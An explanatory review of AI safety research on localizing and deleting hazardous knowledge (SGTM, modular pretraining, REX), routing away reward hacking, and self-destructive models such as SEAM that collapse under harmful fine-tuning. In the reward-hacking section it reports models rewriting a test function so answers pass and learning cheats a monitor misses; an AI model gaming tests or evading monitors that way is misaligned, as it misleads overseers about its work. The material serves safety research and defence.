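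Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting the reserved parts, they expressed the model's losses as compute penalties. A penalty of 5% means that ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 5% less computation.

| Subject of the text | SGTM | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out |
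|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they used the same computation on fewer subjects. SGTM made the model slightly worse at general knowledge and much worse at subjects close to biology. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a model also learns about medicine from biology articles, and even the narrower filter had a 7% penalty.

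The removal was durable. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the original loss, about as many as the filtered models, while a model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles activations, needed only 13 million. But the version of SGTM that removed biology most cleanly had also learned it poorly, with a biology penalty of 85% before deletion and 99% after. A looser version had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after.

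*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) puts several removable modules in one model. The main test used an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off the unwanted modules gave about the same results as training separate models on filtered data, and took one training run instead of five. In a smaller test on children's stories, the modular model performed as well on the general stories as a model trained the ordinary way with 94% as much computation. The figure for filtering was 96%.

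A simpler method did about as well as gradient routing in the main test. It trained a model without the restricted subjects, then taught it each one through a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Clean removal therefore seems to depend mostly on keeping a subject out of the shared weights, which doesn't always require gradient routing. Routing had a clearer advantage when half of the labels were missing. It reduced performance on the removed subjects to that of a model trained normally with 60% of the computation, compared with 85% for filtering.

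The results held in models with up to five billion parameters, and removal became more effective as model size increased. However, Roland and colleagues measured loss instead of performance on practical tasks, and they did not test whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate a harmful capability from a useful one if the two overlap substantially.

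### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods control where a model stores knowledge when first learning it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move knowledge that a model already had. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

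In each layer, REX copies the eight experts that hazardous text activates most often relative to general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copied experts, and general text updates only the original ones. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light version of RMU to suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Each pair shows scores, in percent, before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training. Guessing would score 25% on the test of hazardous biology.

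| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 → 84.0 | 82.4 → 82.2 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 → 78.3 | 82.4 → 82.0 |
| REX, copies deleted before the training | 32.4 → 63.0 | 77.2 → 79.4 |
| REX, copies present during the training, then deleted | 32.4 → 42.8 | 77.2 → 78.7 |

Jin and colleagues' full procedure lowers the MMLU score by 5.2 points, while RMU alone does not lower it. Moving the knowledge and suppressing the remainder lowers the score by 2.3 points, and deleting the copies then lowers it from 80.1% to 77.2%. Their statement that deletion changes MMLU by less than three points is correct, but it covers only that last step. In the three models they tested, 57–75% of the loss came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the MMLU questions.

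The last two rows also limit what we can conclude about durability. REX did best when the copies were present during the instruction training, because they absorbed much of the hazardous knowledge that the model would otherwise have regained. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the third row is closer to their situation. In that row, the score on hazardous biology rose by about 31 points.

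### Removing a behavior instead of knowledge

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles to solve in code and a test function that it could rewrite to make any answer pass. An automatic monitor detected one kind of cheating and missed the others.

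The researchers added two sets of neurons to the model, one of them removable. Answers that the monitor flagged updated only the removable set, while all other answers updated both. During training, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the removable neurons, it almost never cheated in any way. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers instead penalized flagged answers, the model learned to cheat in a way that the monitor missed, and did so on about 26% of its answers.

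Deleting the removable neurons can also remove useful skills, because honest answers train those neurons too. In tests on a much smaller model in six simple environments, routing often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalties did.

Removal can also go further than a developer might want. Ward and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, then explicitly told it to cheat. The trained model never cheated, while the untrained model cheated on roughly 30% of tasks. They note that this may be undesirable because the trained model ignored an instruction. The result comes from one training run and 99 test tasks.

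### Training a model to collapse

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, wanted to make removing safety training as costly as possible. With their method, SEAM, a model behaves normally until someone fine-tunes it on harmful answers, which also damages its other abilities. SEAM trains the model to minimize

L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + β cos(g_harm, g_benign)

The first term falls as the loss on harmful answers rises, so a model with a low total needs more training before it will give such answers. The second is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, which keeps the model refusing coherently. The third is the cosine between the gradients of the losses on harmful and harmless answers. Training pushes this cosine toward −1, so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. The coefficients α and β weight the second and third terms.

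A small training step that lowers the loss on harmful answers raises the loss on harmless ones when the cosine between the two losses' gradients is negative. If both gradients have length 2 and the step size is 0.01, the step raises the loss on harmless answers by 0.02 when the cosine is −0.5 and lowers it by 0.02 when the cosine is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to five Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after harmful fine-tuning of increasing strength. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100, and general ability is the average percentage score on four standard tests.

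| Harmful fine-tuning | Original: harmfulness | Original: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Intermediate | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

SEAM lowered the model's general ability by only 0.8 points before any harmful fine-tuning. The strongest fine-tuning then cut its score almost in half, leaving it close to guessing on some of the tests. Without the cosine term, harmful fine-tuning hardly affected general ability, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

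Ordinary test scores would not have predicted this, because the two models scored almost the same beforehand. The similarity between harmful and harmless texts would not have predicted it either, since SEAM changes the model and not the texts. Gradient similarity might have, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it predicts how much ability a model loses.

In a related design, *CTRAP* (2025) simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that such a step would ruin the model. According to *Antibody* (2026), harmful fine-tuning makes a CTRAP-trained model repeat a single token, even in response to harmless requests. Wang and colleagues mention two other designs: SDD, which makes high-quality answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning, and Token Buncher, which protects against harmful reinforcement learning. In independent tests, *TamperBench* (2026) found that current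 defenses of this broad type, which developers add during alignment training, were largely unsuccessful.

### Genes that share the same DNA

Synthetic biologists have built a similar dependence into cells. An added gene often slows a bacterium's growth, so mutants that have lost the gene can take over the population. In 2019, Blazejewski and colleagues used a computer program to design overlapping genes, in which one stretch of DNA encodes two proteins. If the cell needs one of the proteins to live, mutations that disable the other tend to kill the cell.

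This is possible because cells read DNA three letters at a time, and the same letters can code for different amino acids depending on where reading starts. In the sequence GCTG, the first three letters code for alanine and the last three for leucine. Changing the T to a C gives GCCG. The first three letters still code for alanine, but the last three now code for proline. A mutation that has no effect on one protein can therefore alter the other.

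The comparison between overlapping genes and SEAM is imperfect. The genes share DNA letters, so they stay linked as long as they overlap. SEAM sets the angle between two gradients at one point in parameter space, and that angle can change as fine-tuning moves the parameters. Damaged cells also die out on their own, whereas a person who damages a model can return to a saved copy and try again.

### Durable or correctable safety

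Making safety training hard to remove can also make its mistakes hard to correct. For example, SEAM's harmful examples might include questions about drug overdoses that a poison-control center later needs the model to answer. Training the model to answer them would resemble harmful fine-tuning, which SEAM is meant to make damaging to the model's general capabilities.

The trap also works on categories of harmful content that weren't used to build it. Wang and colleagues built one version using seven categories, then fine-tuned the model on others. At the strongest setting, its general ability fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. This makes the defense more useful, but it also means a developer can't easily tell which corrections are safe.

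Some corrections to a SEAM model do work. After the researchers fine-tuned one on 2,000 harmless requests that sounded sensitive, it wrongly refused 8% of safe requests in a separate test, down from 16%, and its general ability rose slightly. The original developer can also keep a copy from before SEAM, correct that copy and apply SEAM again, which people who have only the released model can't do. Applying SEAM took only 500 training steps in these experiments.

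Legitimate fine-tuning could also set off the collapse by accident, though the evidence so far is reassuring. SEAM models learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original model did. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the SEAM model's harmfulness score rose only to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the original. Wang and colleagues say its general ability declines gradually as the share of harmful data grows, but the scores they report barely fall. But the harmless data in this test came from the same collection they used to build the trap. Data from a hospital or a security company would be a harder test, because it might look more like the harmful examples.

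A collapse deters an attacker only if the attacker needs the abilities it destroys. Someone who wants help with one narrow task might accept a model that can no longer do mathematics, or try to repair it. Wang and colleagues report that the damaged models' harmful answers were mostly uninformative and that their abilities were very hard to restore. They mostly leave attacks that aim to preserve those abilities to future work. SEAM defends against fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether deleting a refusal direction would cause a similar collapse.

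The best choice depends on who should be able to remove the behavior. Routing refusal into a separate module would make it easy for a developer to correct, but anyone with the model's weights could delete it. Hazardous knowledge is better suited to a removable module, because the developer can delete it before releasing the model. Refusal would then have less need to be hard to remove, so developers could more easily leave it open to correction. In the experiments with SGTM and REX, this approach to removing knowledge weakened performance in subjects such as medicine and biology.
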